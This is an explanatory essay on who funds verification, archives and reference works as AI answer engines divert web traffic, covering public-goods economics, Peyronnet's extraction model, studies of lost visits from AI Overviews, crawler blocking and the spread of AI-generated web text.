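# Who pays for verification, archives and reference works when AI weakens the open web

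## What epistemic infrastructure is and why it is hard to fund

Epistemic infrastructure is the set of institutions and systems that check claims, keep records and compile reference knowledge for everyone. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Reporters at PolitiFact, an American news organisation, check politicians' claims against the evidence and publish a verdict with their sources. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, keeps records, including dated copies of web pages that their owners have since changed or deleted. Wikipedia compiles reference knowledge in articles that volunteers write and correct, and a non-profit, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs its servers. Anyone can use all three for free, which is a large part of their value and also the main reason they are hard to fund.

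Some scholars use the term more broadly. *Beyond Tools* (2025), a paper on AI in education, borrows a definition that covers every channel through which people create, pass on and validate knowledge, and gives weather forecasting as an example. *Sustaining Knowledge Infrastructures* (2025) relies on the historian Paul Edwards, who wrote of "robust networks of people, artifacts, and institutions" that routinely produce and maintain knowledge of the world. The narrower sense covers testing claims, saving them and putting them where others can find them, but not the weather stations and laboratories that produce the original findings. AI systems depend on this work too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) calls for support for the human "stewards" of knowledge, partly because future AI systems will need to build on their critically examined work.

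### Public goods, common-pool resources and club goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, as with a doughnut. It is excludable if the provider can keep out people who do not pay, at a cost that makes the effort worthwhile. Hess and Ostrom (2007), whose work on shared knowledge returns further on, use a fourfold scheme that Vincent and Elinor Ostrom drew up in 1977. Applied to reference works, it looks like this:

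| | Use leaves as much for others | Use leaves less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep non-payers out** | Public good: an encyclopedia article | Common-pool resource: the servers behind the article |
| **Easy to keep non-payers out** | Club good: a subscription database | Private good: a printed atlas |

A million people can read the Wikipedia article on Lisbon and leave it exactly as it was. The free licence lets anybody republish it, so a toll at the gate would only send readers to a copy. (A formal label shares the name. According to *Mining the commons*, the Digital Public Goods Alliance recognised Wikipedia in early 2025 as a "Digital Public Good", which means an open digital resource that serves the UN's development goals under governance in the public interest. The economists' term carries no such approval.)

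The servers, however, can handle only so many requests at once. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) adds that the bandwidth for multimedia downloads had grown by half since January 2024, and that the foundation was struggling to serve human readers during traffic spikes. Crawler requests cost more to serve because people mostly ask for popular pages, which are stored on machines near them, while crawlers also request articles nobody has opened for months, which must come from the central servers. The foundation summarised the problem as "Our content is free, but our infrastructure is not." Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) points out that money a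 non-profit spends on coping with scrapers cannot go on volunteers, preservation or new collections.

A subscription database is as non-rival as Wikipedia, but its publisher can charge because readers need a password. A newspaper's back issues are a public good while they are open on the web and become a club good when the publisher puts them behind a paywall, even though their content is the same. Much epistemic infrastructure is therefore free because the people who run it have decided not to exclude anyone.

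### How much is worth paying for

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954, in a paper under three pages long. With a private good, each buyer buys until one more unit is worth only its price. With a public good everybody gets the same unit at the same time, so their benefits add up, and the right amount is the one at which

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB is what one more unit is worth to each of the *n* users and MC is what that unit costs. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, although Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had both seen the rule before him.

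If an archive costs $2,000 a year and has a thousand readers who each value it at $3 a year, it is worth building, because together they value it at $3,000. The same comparison determines how large the archive should be. If a bigger collection would cost another $800 and be worth another 50 cents to each reader, the extra value is only $500, so the archive should stay as it is.

Suppose one reader is deciding whether to give $2, and that money buys the archive in proportion, so that $2 pays for a thousandth of it. The reader values the whole archive at $3, so a thousandth is worth $0.003 to him or her. The gift creates $3 of value in all, but $2.997 of it goes to other people. A reader who weighs only his or her own benefit therefore keeps the $2 and uses whatever archive the others pay for, which is called free riding. If all thousand readers do this, there is no archive, and together they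 are $1,000 a year worse off than if each had given $2.

The shortfall grows with the number of users. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two people each value a public good at the square root of its quantity, and each unit of the good costs one unit of money. The right amount is one unit, where their combined benefit from a little more equals its cost. A person who held all the money and considered only his own benefit would stop at a quarter of a unit. If the same formula is applied to a thousand people with the same tastes, the right amount rises to 250,000 units, but voluntary giving by people who think only of themselves stays at a quarter of a unit in total. The square root makes these numbers extreme, but the shortfall generally grows because each new user adds to the good's total value without increasing anyone's private reason to pay.

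A fee can cover the archive's cost, but it excludes readers who could be served for almost nothing. Suppose half the archive's readers value it at $5 and half at $1, which again makes $3,000. A $4 subscription raises $2,000 from the first five hundred, exactly covering the cost. The other five hundred don't subscribe, so $500 of value is lost each year. For verification, the loss arguably goes beyond the value to the excluded readers, because people who won't pay to check a rumour may repeat it.

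Asking people what the archive is worth to them also fails. If their answers determine their share of the bill, "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", as Samuelson wrote in a line quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017). Enthusiasts have reason to exaggerate if their answers don't affect what they pay. Samuelson concluded that no decentralised market or voting system could find the right amount, and Hammond notes in *The Economist as Social Physician* that he did not offer a method that would. Taxation solves half of the problem by making free riders pay, but the government still has to guess how much to spend. Bergstrom jokes that the ideal finance ministry of the 1960s textbooks would need an "Investigative branch" to find out what citizens really want.

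Even honest answers to a survey of readers would not settle an archive's budget. In another of Bergstrom's examples, Claude and Dorothy share a fixed sum, and Claude cares more than Dorothy about the public good. The efficient spending on the public good ranges from about half of the sum to about two thirds, and it rises with Claude's share of the remaining money. So the right size for an archive depends in part on who ought to have the money, which a survey cannot decide.

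Early critics of Samuelson objected that hardly anything real fits his definition of a public good. Hammond recounts that in 1955 Stephen Enke listed highways, hospitals and public libraries as things that serve one person better when others stay away. Samuelson granted the point and replied that most government services are blends of purely public and purely private goods. Hess and Ostrom class libraries as common-pool resources because a borrowed book is unavailable to others and a reading room has limited seats. Websites are also blends, since any number of people can read the text but heavy traffic can overload the servers. This matters for funding because a host could charge heavy users for the load they put on the servers and still leave the text free.

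### Taxes, gifts and the warm glow

Tax money may also displace gifts. Suppose two hundred of the archive's readers give $10 each, for a total of $2,000. The government then taxes each of them $4 and gives the archive the $800. If these donors care only about how much money the archive has, each will cut the gift to $6, and the archive will still end up with $2,000. Economists call this crowding out. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that small transfers among people who already give leave the total unchanged, while larger ones change who gives and therefore the total. A tax that also fell on the eight hundred readers who give nothing would leave the archive with more money, even though the donors would cut back somewhat.

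The prediction of full crowding out fits the evidence poorly. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if donors were purely altruistic, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the economy grew, which is hard to reconcile with the many people who send small sums to large charities. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from giving itself, along with relief from guilt or social pressure. Paying a tax brings no such glow, so a donor taxed $4 reduces the gift by less than $4. In Andreoni's laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, subjects who paid a tax towards the public good reduced their own contributions by less than the tax. Field studies of real charities also find that crowding out is far from complete.

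A grant will usually leave an archive or reference work with more money than before. But donors who give partly for the warm glow will favour whatever gives them that feeling, and a familiar encyclopedia probably does so better than a store of old web pages that few of them have ever needed. The warm glow also gives donors no reason to bring their total gifts to the amount the Samuelson condition requires.

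### The commons as a third option

Fees and taxes correspond to the two remedies that economists long considered for any shared resource, private ownership and government control. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the choice famous in 1968 with his "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who share a pasture ruin it because each gains from adding one more animal. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, object that Hardin assumed a pasture open to all comers, with users who never talk to one another or change the rules. Real users often do both, agreeing on who may take what, watching each other and punishing cheats. Hess and Ostrom's 2007 book applies the idea to knowledge. A knowledge commons is a shared body of knowledge whose community makes and enforces its rules. Wikipedia is the obvious example, since volunteers wrote its policies on sourcing and neutrality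 and also apply them.

Unlike the grass in a pasture, ideas do not run out, and Hess and Ostrom remark that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. They see the usual dangers to a knowledge commons as enclosure (fencing off what used to be open), pollution with bad material, and failure to keep going. A fishery also exists before anyone fishes it, whereas somebody has to write an encyclopedia. That may be one reason why research on knowledge commons, as Madison (2024) describes it in *Knowledge Commons*, both borrows from Elinor Ostrom's studies of natural resources and departs from them.

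Self-government does not abolish free riding either. Hess and Ostrom (2003) point out that good rules and the work of enforcing them are themselves public goods, since everyone in the community gains from them whether or not they contributed. Some communities overcome this problem, and Ostrom's eight design principles describe the ones that last. Volunteers can supply the articles and the rules, but servers, electricity, lawyers and disk drives cost money, which has to come from a market, a state or a donor.

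### Training on a page and fetching a page

AI companies use these institutions' web pages both to train models and to answer questions, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to be paid. In training, the developer gathers pages in bulk, mixes them with billions of others and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. The finished model does not look up those pages, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in the training data. Its knowledge stops at the date of the last data it was trained on. What it learned from any one article has merged with everything else, and as a rule nobody can trace an answer back to the pages that shaped it.

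Fetching, which engineers call retrieval, happens later, when a user asks a question. The system runs a search, collects a handful of pages and gives their text to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from them, often with links. If a bridge closes on a Tuesday and a volunteer updates its Wikipedia article that evening, a system that fetches the article on Wednesday can report the closure and cite its source, even if the model's training data ended before the bridge closed.

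When an AI system fetches a page to answer a question, the host's server logs the request, so the host can in principle charge for each fetch. It can't count the answers a company produces from its own saved copy. Training use can't be counted this way either, because one copy can serve for several models, and a developer may get it from a third party that crawled the site years ago. Payment for training therefore has to be a lump sum for a collection or a subscription to a regular feed. Fetching is also the use that competes directly with the host, since a reader who already has the answer has less reason to visit the page, where the advertisement or the appeal for donations is.

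Hosts that want to allow one use and refuse the other have only crude tools, usually robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each named crawler may not visit. Noroozian and colleagues complain that some crawlers give false names and that a name need not reveal what the copying is for. Sites that respond by blocking broadly can shut out researchers and web archives as well. The group wants standards that at least distinguish AI crawlers, search crawlers and archiving crawlers. Without them, a host under heavy load has a strong reason to require a login, which turns a public good into a club good, the outcome these institutions exist to avoid. The money could instead come from taxpayers, donors, technology platforms, dues-paying members, AI companies, firms subject to a levy (a compulsory charge with a stated purpose) or sponsors of matching funds.

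## How AI answers remove the visits that paid for web content

For some twenty-five years, publishers let search engines copy their pages for free because the engines sent them readers. A search company kept a copy of each page in its index and showed searchers a title, a line or two of text and a link. Readers who clicked might see an advertisement, take out a subscription or, on a charity's site, donate. Publishers and search companies signed no contract. A publisher could use robots.txt to turn away a search company's crawler, but few did. As late as September 2025, only 4 per cent of the million most-visited websites blocked Google's search crawler, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*.

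Publishers complained about free copying long before AI, and the evidence mostly went against them. After Google News, which lists headlines with short excerpts, closed in Spain in December 2014, Spaniards read roughly 20 per cent less news overall, a result cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). People who see an excerpt have to click for the rest of the story, whereas a generated answer often contains the part they wanted. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, generated summaries that usually appear above the links, to all American searchers. It later added AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions on the search page itself. Since Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's searches, publishers could not simply move to an engine that still worked the old way.

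### Peyronnet's model of a shrinking corpus

Lost clicks hurt publishers, but whether they harm everyone else depends on how publishers respond. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, August 2026) models one possibility mathematically. It treats the part of the web that crawlers may read as a common-pool resource, because pages go out of date and somebody has to pay for new ones. If search visits pay for new pages, a search engine that keeps those visits for itself depletes this resource, much as a fishing fleet depletes fish stocks.

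The central quantity is the extraction rate *e*, the share of a page's value that an AI answer engine keeps without sending a visit back. At *e* = 0 the engine is an old-fashioned search engine, and at *e* = 1 nobody clicks through. Publishers differ in quality, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. Each publisher compares two incomes and stays open to the crawler if

r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

The left side is the income from search, which is *r* per unit of quality if all the visits arrive, less the fraction *e* that the engine keeps. The right side is what the publisher would earn by shutting the crawler out and relying on subscriptions, licences or a loyal audience, where ω is the income per unit of quality and κ is a fixed cost of closing. Peyronnet assumes that *r* is larger than ω and ω larger than κ, so full search traffic earns more than the alternatives, but the best publishers can still make a living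 without it.

The best publishers put up paywalls first, because subscription income rises with quality and the cost of closing does not. In Peyronnet's worked example, a publisher of the highest quality would earn 1 from search if the engine took nothing (*r*), or 0.6 from subscriptions (ω) less a closing cost of 0.3 (κ). It therefore earns 1 − *e* by staying open and 0.3 by closing, and closes once *e* passes 0.70. A publisher with θ = 0.5 would earn nothing behind a paywall, so it stays open whatever the engine takes. Below 0.70 no publisher closes, even though search income may have fallen by up to 70 per cent, so counting blocked crawlers would not reveal the decline.

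The publishers who stay open have less to spend on new content. Peyronnet writes the renewal rate as n(e) = πr(1 − e)μ(e), where π converts revenue into content and μ(e) is the combined quality of the publishers still open. Extraction lowers renewal twice, by cutting each publisher's income and by driving out the publishers who contributed most. It also makes content lose value faster. An engine can easily summarise a lasting explanation, so publishers have reason to shift towards live data and running updates that go stale within days. Peyronnet assumes that the rate at which the corpus loses value rises linearly with extraction, λ(e) = λ(0) + δe, and does not derive this from publishers' choices.

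The volume of usable content, *N*, then changes according to

dN/dt = n(e)N(1 − N/K) − λ(e)N

where *K* is the most that readers' attention and the supply of topics can support. While renewal outpaces decay, the volume settles at K(1 − λ/n). The threshold is the rate *e*\* at which the two are equal, n(e\*) = λ(e\*), and above it the corpus shrinks towards nothing.

In the worked example, a web without extraction renews itself at 0.6 per period and decays at 0.05, so its content settles at 92 per cent of the maximum. When extraction, *e*, reaches 0.70, renewal has fallen to 0.18 and decay has risen to 0.12, which leaves a third of the maximum. At about 0.738 both rates are 0.124 and nothing survives, so a rise of less than 0.04 in *e* eliminates that last third. Only about a ninth of publishers, the best ones, have closed by then, and most of the damage comes from lost income at sites that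 are still open.

Peyronnet chose these numbers, rather than estimating them, so that publishers would begin to leave before the corpus collapsed, and changing them moves the threshold. Without the shift to perishable content (δ = 0), the threshold would be about 0.83. Nobody has measured *e* either, and it would be hard to measure because Peyronnet uses it at once for the visits an answer replaces, the value the engine keeps and the pressure that publishers react to.

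### Why more engines take more

Peyronnet measures an engine's earnings as the extraction rate times the average quality of the open publishers times the volume of the corpus. A company that owned the only engine and cared about long-term earnings would weigh taking a larger share of each page against having fewer pages to draw on. With the example numbers, it would choose an extraction rate of 0.537.

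Suppose two companies share the searches equally and both start at a rate of 0.537. If one raises its rate to 0.60, the average rate that publishers face rises only to about 0.57, because the other's hasn't changed. The corpus shrinks a little. The company that raised its rate earns about 5 per cent more, and its rival earns about 6 per cent less. The rival has the same reason to raise its rate, and both end up at 0.615, where each earns about 5 per cent less than if both had stayed at 0.537. With more companies, each bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

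| Engines sharing the searches | Extraction rate each chooses | Volume that survives, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.615 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.690 | 36% |
| 6 to 17 | 0.700 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.724 | 14% |

The rate pauses at 0.70 because further extraction would drive out the best publishers and lower the quality of every engine's answers. Even with fifty engines it stays below 0.738, since companies that care about the long run do not want to destroy the corpus. Companies that care only about the quality of today's answers take the volume of the corpus as given. With seven or more of them in the worked example, each does best by taking everything, whatever the others do, and the corpus is destroyed. One company stopping would not save it, because the average rate would still be above the threshold. This is awkward for competition authorities, who usually want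 more search engines, because in this model extra engines make things worse unless something else holds the rate down, such as a minimum number of visits that every engine must send back.

Peyronnet then adds users and assumes that they always prefer a direct answer to a link, so for any given corpus, more extraction makes them happier. In the long run, though, extraction shrinks the corpus, which hurts both users and the engine. Users then do best at a lower rate than even a lone engine would choose because, unlike the engine, they also get some value from visiting pages. If they value a visit half as much as a direct answer, their best long-run rate in the worked example is about 0.35, against 0.537 for the lone engine. If visits were worth nothing to them, the two rates would be the same.

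No single user can act on this, because one person's clicks don't keep a publisher in business. Satisfaction surveys are also a poor guide. A company or regulator that raised the extraction rate whenever users reported being happier would pass the threshold, because the reports would stay favourable throughout.

The model fits a newspaper better than an encyclopedia. Wikipedia's free licence rules out a paywall, so it stays open at any extraction rate and just loses visits. Its writers are volunteers, so new content depends less on revenue, although visits also bring in donors and new editors. Peyronnet also cites a contrasting model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI takes over the easy contributions and training on what people write can raise the overall quality of what everyone reads.

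### How many visits the answers take

The largest study of lost visits, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) of the University of Washington, used public monthly counts of readers reaching each Wikipedia article from outside search engines. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin to introduce them in the European Union until early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The study therefore compared each English article with the German or French article on the same subject, before and after May 2024. This comparison cancels most of any jump in interest that occurs in every language, such as when a film star dies.

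Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan matched 499,927 English Wikipedia articles with German ones and 530,873 with French ones, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German and 4.82 per cent relative to the French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month out of roughly 1.95 billion. Peyronnet and Zhang and colleagues both cite an earlier version of the study that put the loss at about 15 per cent, a figure replaced in the October 2026 version. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a loss of this size would cost a site with advertisements between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

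The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The method assumes that traffic to the language editions would have followed parallel trends without AI Overviews, but small gaps between them had already appeared before May 2024. The result holds if later gaps unrelated to the overviews were no more than about 40 per cent as large as the biggest earlier gap for German, or 35 per cent for French, which leaves only moderate room for error. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5 per cent, but it covered fewer months and a less similar readership. The count also excludes further articles readers would have opened after arriving, so the total loss could be larger. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

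An experiment gives firmer evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install an extension in their desktop Chrome browsers for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly assigned group. For another, it silently removed the overviews and moved the ordinary results up. Over 95 per cent of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. A third group was sent to AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed in that group clicked through to websites even less, but so many others quit or found ways around AI Mode that the group's results are only suggestive.

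Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites with the overview and 0.61 without it. In a later revision, Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8 per cent and found that searches ending without any click rose by 34.5 per cent. On the other 58 per cent of searches the groups behaved alike, as expected if overviews caused the loss. Nearly all of the loss came when the overview was at the top of the page, as it was more than 80 per cent of the time. Overviews lower down made no difference, though Google may place them there for different kinds of question.

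The estimates of 5 per cent and 40 per cent differ mostly because the studies averaged over different searches and readers. The 40 per cent applies only to searches that triggered an overview. Across all searches, the experiment's first figures imply a loss of about 15 per cent. The Wikipedia figure includes readers in countries that had no overviews for some or all of 2024. If the whole loss had fallen on American readers, it would have been about 13 per cent of their search visits. Their actual loss was somewhat smaller, because Google extended overviews to Britain and India in August 2024. Neither figure measures Peyronnet's *e*, but a web that had lost 15 per cent of its clicks from Google would still be a long way from the 0.70 in the worked example. The worry is that the loss will grow, since overviews could appear on more searches and AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by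 May 2026.

In the experiment, people who had lost the overviews rated their searches as just as easy and useful as those who had kept them. Peyronnet's assumption that users prefer direct answers may therefore give the engines too much credit, although a survey after two weeks could miss a small time saving on each search.

### Why Reddit gained, and Google's reply

Reddit, a site where people discuss subjects in separate communities, did better. Zhang and colleagues studied 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They compared sexually explicit communities, which Google bars from its AI overviews but still lists in ordinary results, with the rest before and after August 2024. Daily comments in the communities open to overviews rose by 12.0 per cent relative to the explicit ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 per cent. The number of new posts showed no clear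 change.

The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built on personal experience as in those built on facts. A summary can lead someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris to the site, since they may want the whole discussion, but someone who asks for the capital of France needs only the answer. After AI Mode let people ask follow-up questions, the experience communities' extra gain in comments disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59 per cent.

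Comments don't measure visits, and Reddit has a data deal with Google and is among the sources that AI overviews cite most. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes the net effect on posting as unsettled, because a summary removes one reason to visit while a prominent link adds another. Even so, the distinction between facts and experience is a bad sign for reference works, because an encyclopedia's date or a fact-checker's verdict fits into a single sentence, which is usually all the reader came for.

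Google denies that web traffic is dwindling. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from one year to the next. Reid argued that people search more and that the remaining clicks are worth more because fewer readers leave immediately. In July 2026 another Google executive, Nick Fox, said that the AI features alone sent "billions of clicks to websites every week". PPC Land, a trade news site for search marketing, noted that Fox gave no total for comparison.

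Agarwal and Sen tested two of Google's points and found support for neither. People with overviews did not search more than the other group, or spend longer on the pages they clicked on. Two weeks is too short to rule out a slow rise in searching, so the experiment can't refute Google's claim about the total. Google could settle the matter by publishing its click data. Reid conceded that some sites were losing traffic while forums, videos and podcasts gained, which agrees with the results from Wikipedia and Reddit. Even if the total were stable, the sites losing traffic would still be worse off. The publisher Ziff Davis, for example, says that its visits from Google's ordinary results fell by about 37 per cent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

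### Who blocks AI crawlers, and what blocking costs

Peyronnet's prediction that the best publishers close first has some support. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million most-visited websites in September 2025. About 25 per cent of the top thousand blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI, compared with about 11 per cent of the whole million. They also studied 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 per cent blocked GPTBot, but only 3.7 per cent of those rated low did.

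The reasons may differ from those in the model. An accurate newspaper probably has more lawyers and a stronger brand as well as better articles, and propagandists want machines to read their sites. But the result for the corpus is the same. In FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training AI, the share from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 per cent in 2020 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. The share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent over the same period, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change. They found no fall in the educational quality of FineWeb's text, and the proportion that counted as educational rose slightly.

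Publishers block crawlers that collect training data more often than crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Only 6.5 per cent of the million sites blocked the crawler ChatGPT uses for such questions, probably because it can bring a link and a reader. All these figures count only requests in robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore, and leave out sites that forbid copying only in their terms of service.

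Blocking AI crawlers can itself reduce visits. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied thirty large American newspaper sites, of which about 75 per cent blocked an OpenAI crawler from mid-2023 on. Because the sites blocked at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare recent blockers with sites that hadn't yet blocked or never did. Within six weeks, visits to the blockers had fallen by about 7 per cent. Two commercial traffic trackers and a panel of American households gave similar figures, so the loss was probably not just the disappearance of bots. The household panel counts only people, but it is small, and its estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

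The estimated loss was no longer statistically significant after about twenty weeks, and no loss appeared among sites ranked 101st to 500th. The second result is hard to reconcile with Peyronnet's fixed cost κ, which should affect small publishers most, although traffic data for small sites are poor. Zhao and Berman suspect that chatbots mentioned the blocking publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

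The same study offers mixed evidence on how publishers adapt. Up to May 2024, the newspapers did not cut the editorial share of the jobs they advertised, as they might have if falling income were already forcing newsroom cuts. They added interactive features and images, which are harder for chatbots to copy. This resembles the shift Peyronnet assumes, though an interactive map need not go out of date faster than an article. The main analysis ends when AI Overviews began, so publishers may have reacted differently since.

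Blocking GPTBot does not keep a publisher's text out of AI Overviews, which Google builds from its ordinary search index. For two years, publishers that tried to keep their text out of the overviews risked losing visibility in search as well. An American judge declined to order a remedy in September 2025 because no publisher had testified. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Agarwal and Sen's experiment now supplies the missing evidence for the inquiries under way in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers leave AI Overviews without dropping in the rankings, and Google said it would offer the controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*).

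Opting out of Google's AI features is still an uncomfortable choice for publishers. One site that did so estimated that the features had been sending it 21 per cent of its clicks, though its ordinary listings may have gained a little afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the AI overviews drew only about 8 per cent of all clicks. They point out that a publisher who opts out still competes with an overview, because Google can write one from other publishers' pages.

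## How synthetic media changes the demand for verified information

A publisher can lose income without losing visitors if those visitors come to trust what they read less. Synthetic media (text, images, audio or video generated by AI) might cause this across the open web, because a reader who can't tell careful pages from fabricated ones has reason to trust both less.

### The lemons argument

The economist George Akerlof worked out the logic for used cars in 1970. Sellers know whether a car is bad (a "lemon" in American slang), but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer still less.

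Suppose 100 health guides are on sale online. Forty are thorough, and each copy is worth $10 to a reader and costs $6 to produce. Forty are passable, worth $6 and costing $3.50. The other twenty are fakes that cost nothing to produce and are worth nothing. Readers know this mix but can't tell the guides apart, so they pay the average value, $6.40, which covers every writer's costs. If someone then uses AI to add twenty more fakes, the average falls to $5.33. That is less than a thorough guide costs, so the thorough writers quit. The remaining forty passable guides and forty fakes are worth $3 on average, which is less than a passable guide costs, so the passable writers quit too, even though all eighty real guides were worth more to readers than they cost to produce.

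Most web pages have no price, but readers support them by visiting, subscribing or donating, and can stop doing so. Akerlof also wrote that sellers usually escape the problem he described through a brand name or a guarantee that sets them apart from the average. The problem therefore threatens the open web only if fakes are common enough to lower average quality and readers have no familiar name to go by.

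### How much of the web AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote or edited about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026. The study sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, going back to 2019, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

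Detectors make two kinds of error, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. A simple correction is

true share = (flagged − false alarms) ÷ (caught − false alarms)

where "false alarms" is the percentage of human pages that the detector wrongly flags and "caught" is the percentage of AI pages that it rightly flags. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with two detectors. They assumed that people wrote practically everything before 2022, so any flag on an older page was a false alarm. Their main detector raised false alarms on 4.5 per cent of English-only pages, but on 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. In a standard test it caught 72 per cent of English AI text. It caught only 36 per cent of AI text in other languages, so the figures for those languages are the least certain.

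*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same free detector and archive as Visokay and colleagues. It flagged 10 per cent of English pages from July 2026 as written with AI, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33 per cent for English-only pages. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but that explains little of the gap. Correcting for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and a 72 per cent detection rate would raise Pew's figure only to about 13 per cent. The rest of the gap probably reflects where each team set the detector's cut-off. Pew's was strict enough to flag only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, so it presumably also missed many pages that AI had only edited.

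The share of AI-generated text is higher among new pages, because the archive also holds years of older writing. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them. The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, which averaged the results of three commercial detectors.

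| Source | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, of any age, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

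The Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages state a date that software can read, so its 35 per cent describes an unusual subset. Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of old articles and missed about 2 per cent or less of a test set written entirely by AI. A person's draft that AI has polished is harder to classify. The AI share that Graphite measures has stayed near half since early 2025. The firm suspects that publishers found AI articles did badly in search, and says they largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, so readers probably see fewer of them than that share suggests.

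AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, about 12 per cent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 per cent in the bottom group of small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. The share was about 6 per cent on American government and university domains and 29.5 per cent on .com. A reader who sticks to well-known institutions therefore sees much less AI text than one who follows any link.

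In the one large test of accuracy, which ended in May 2025 and could have missed a modest effect, Dolezal and colleagues used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims from each web page and paid fifty people to look them up. AI pages resembled one another more closely than human-written pages did, but over 33 monthly samples the rate of false claims did not rise with the share of AI text. Yet most of the American adults surveyed agreed that they were meeting false information more often as AI content spread. In Akerlof's model, buyers know the true average quality, but web readers have to guess it, and a guess that is too low hurts careful publishers just as a real decline would.

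### The liar's dividend

Doubt also helps people caught out by genuine evidence. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called this the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a liar can more easily dismiss a real video. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that the audio in a video of an unlawful order was cloned. The claim can be useful even if the judges never believe it, because it takes no time or money to make and the prosecution may need both to prove that the file is genuine.

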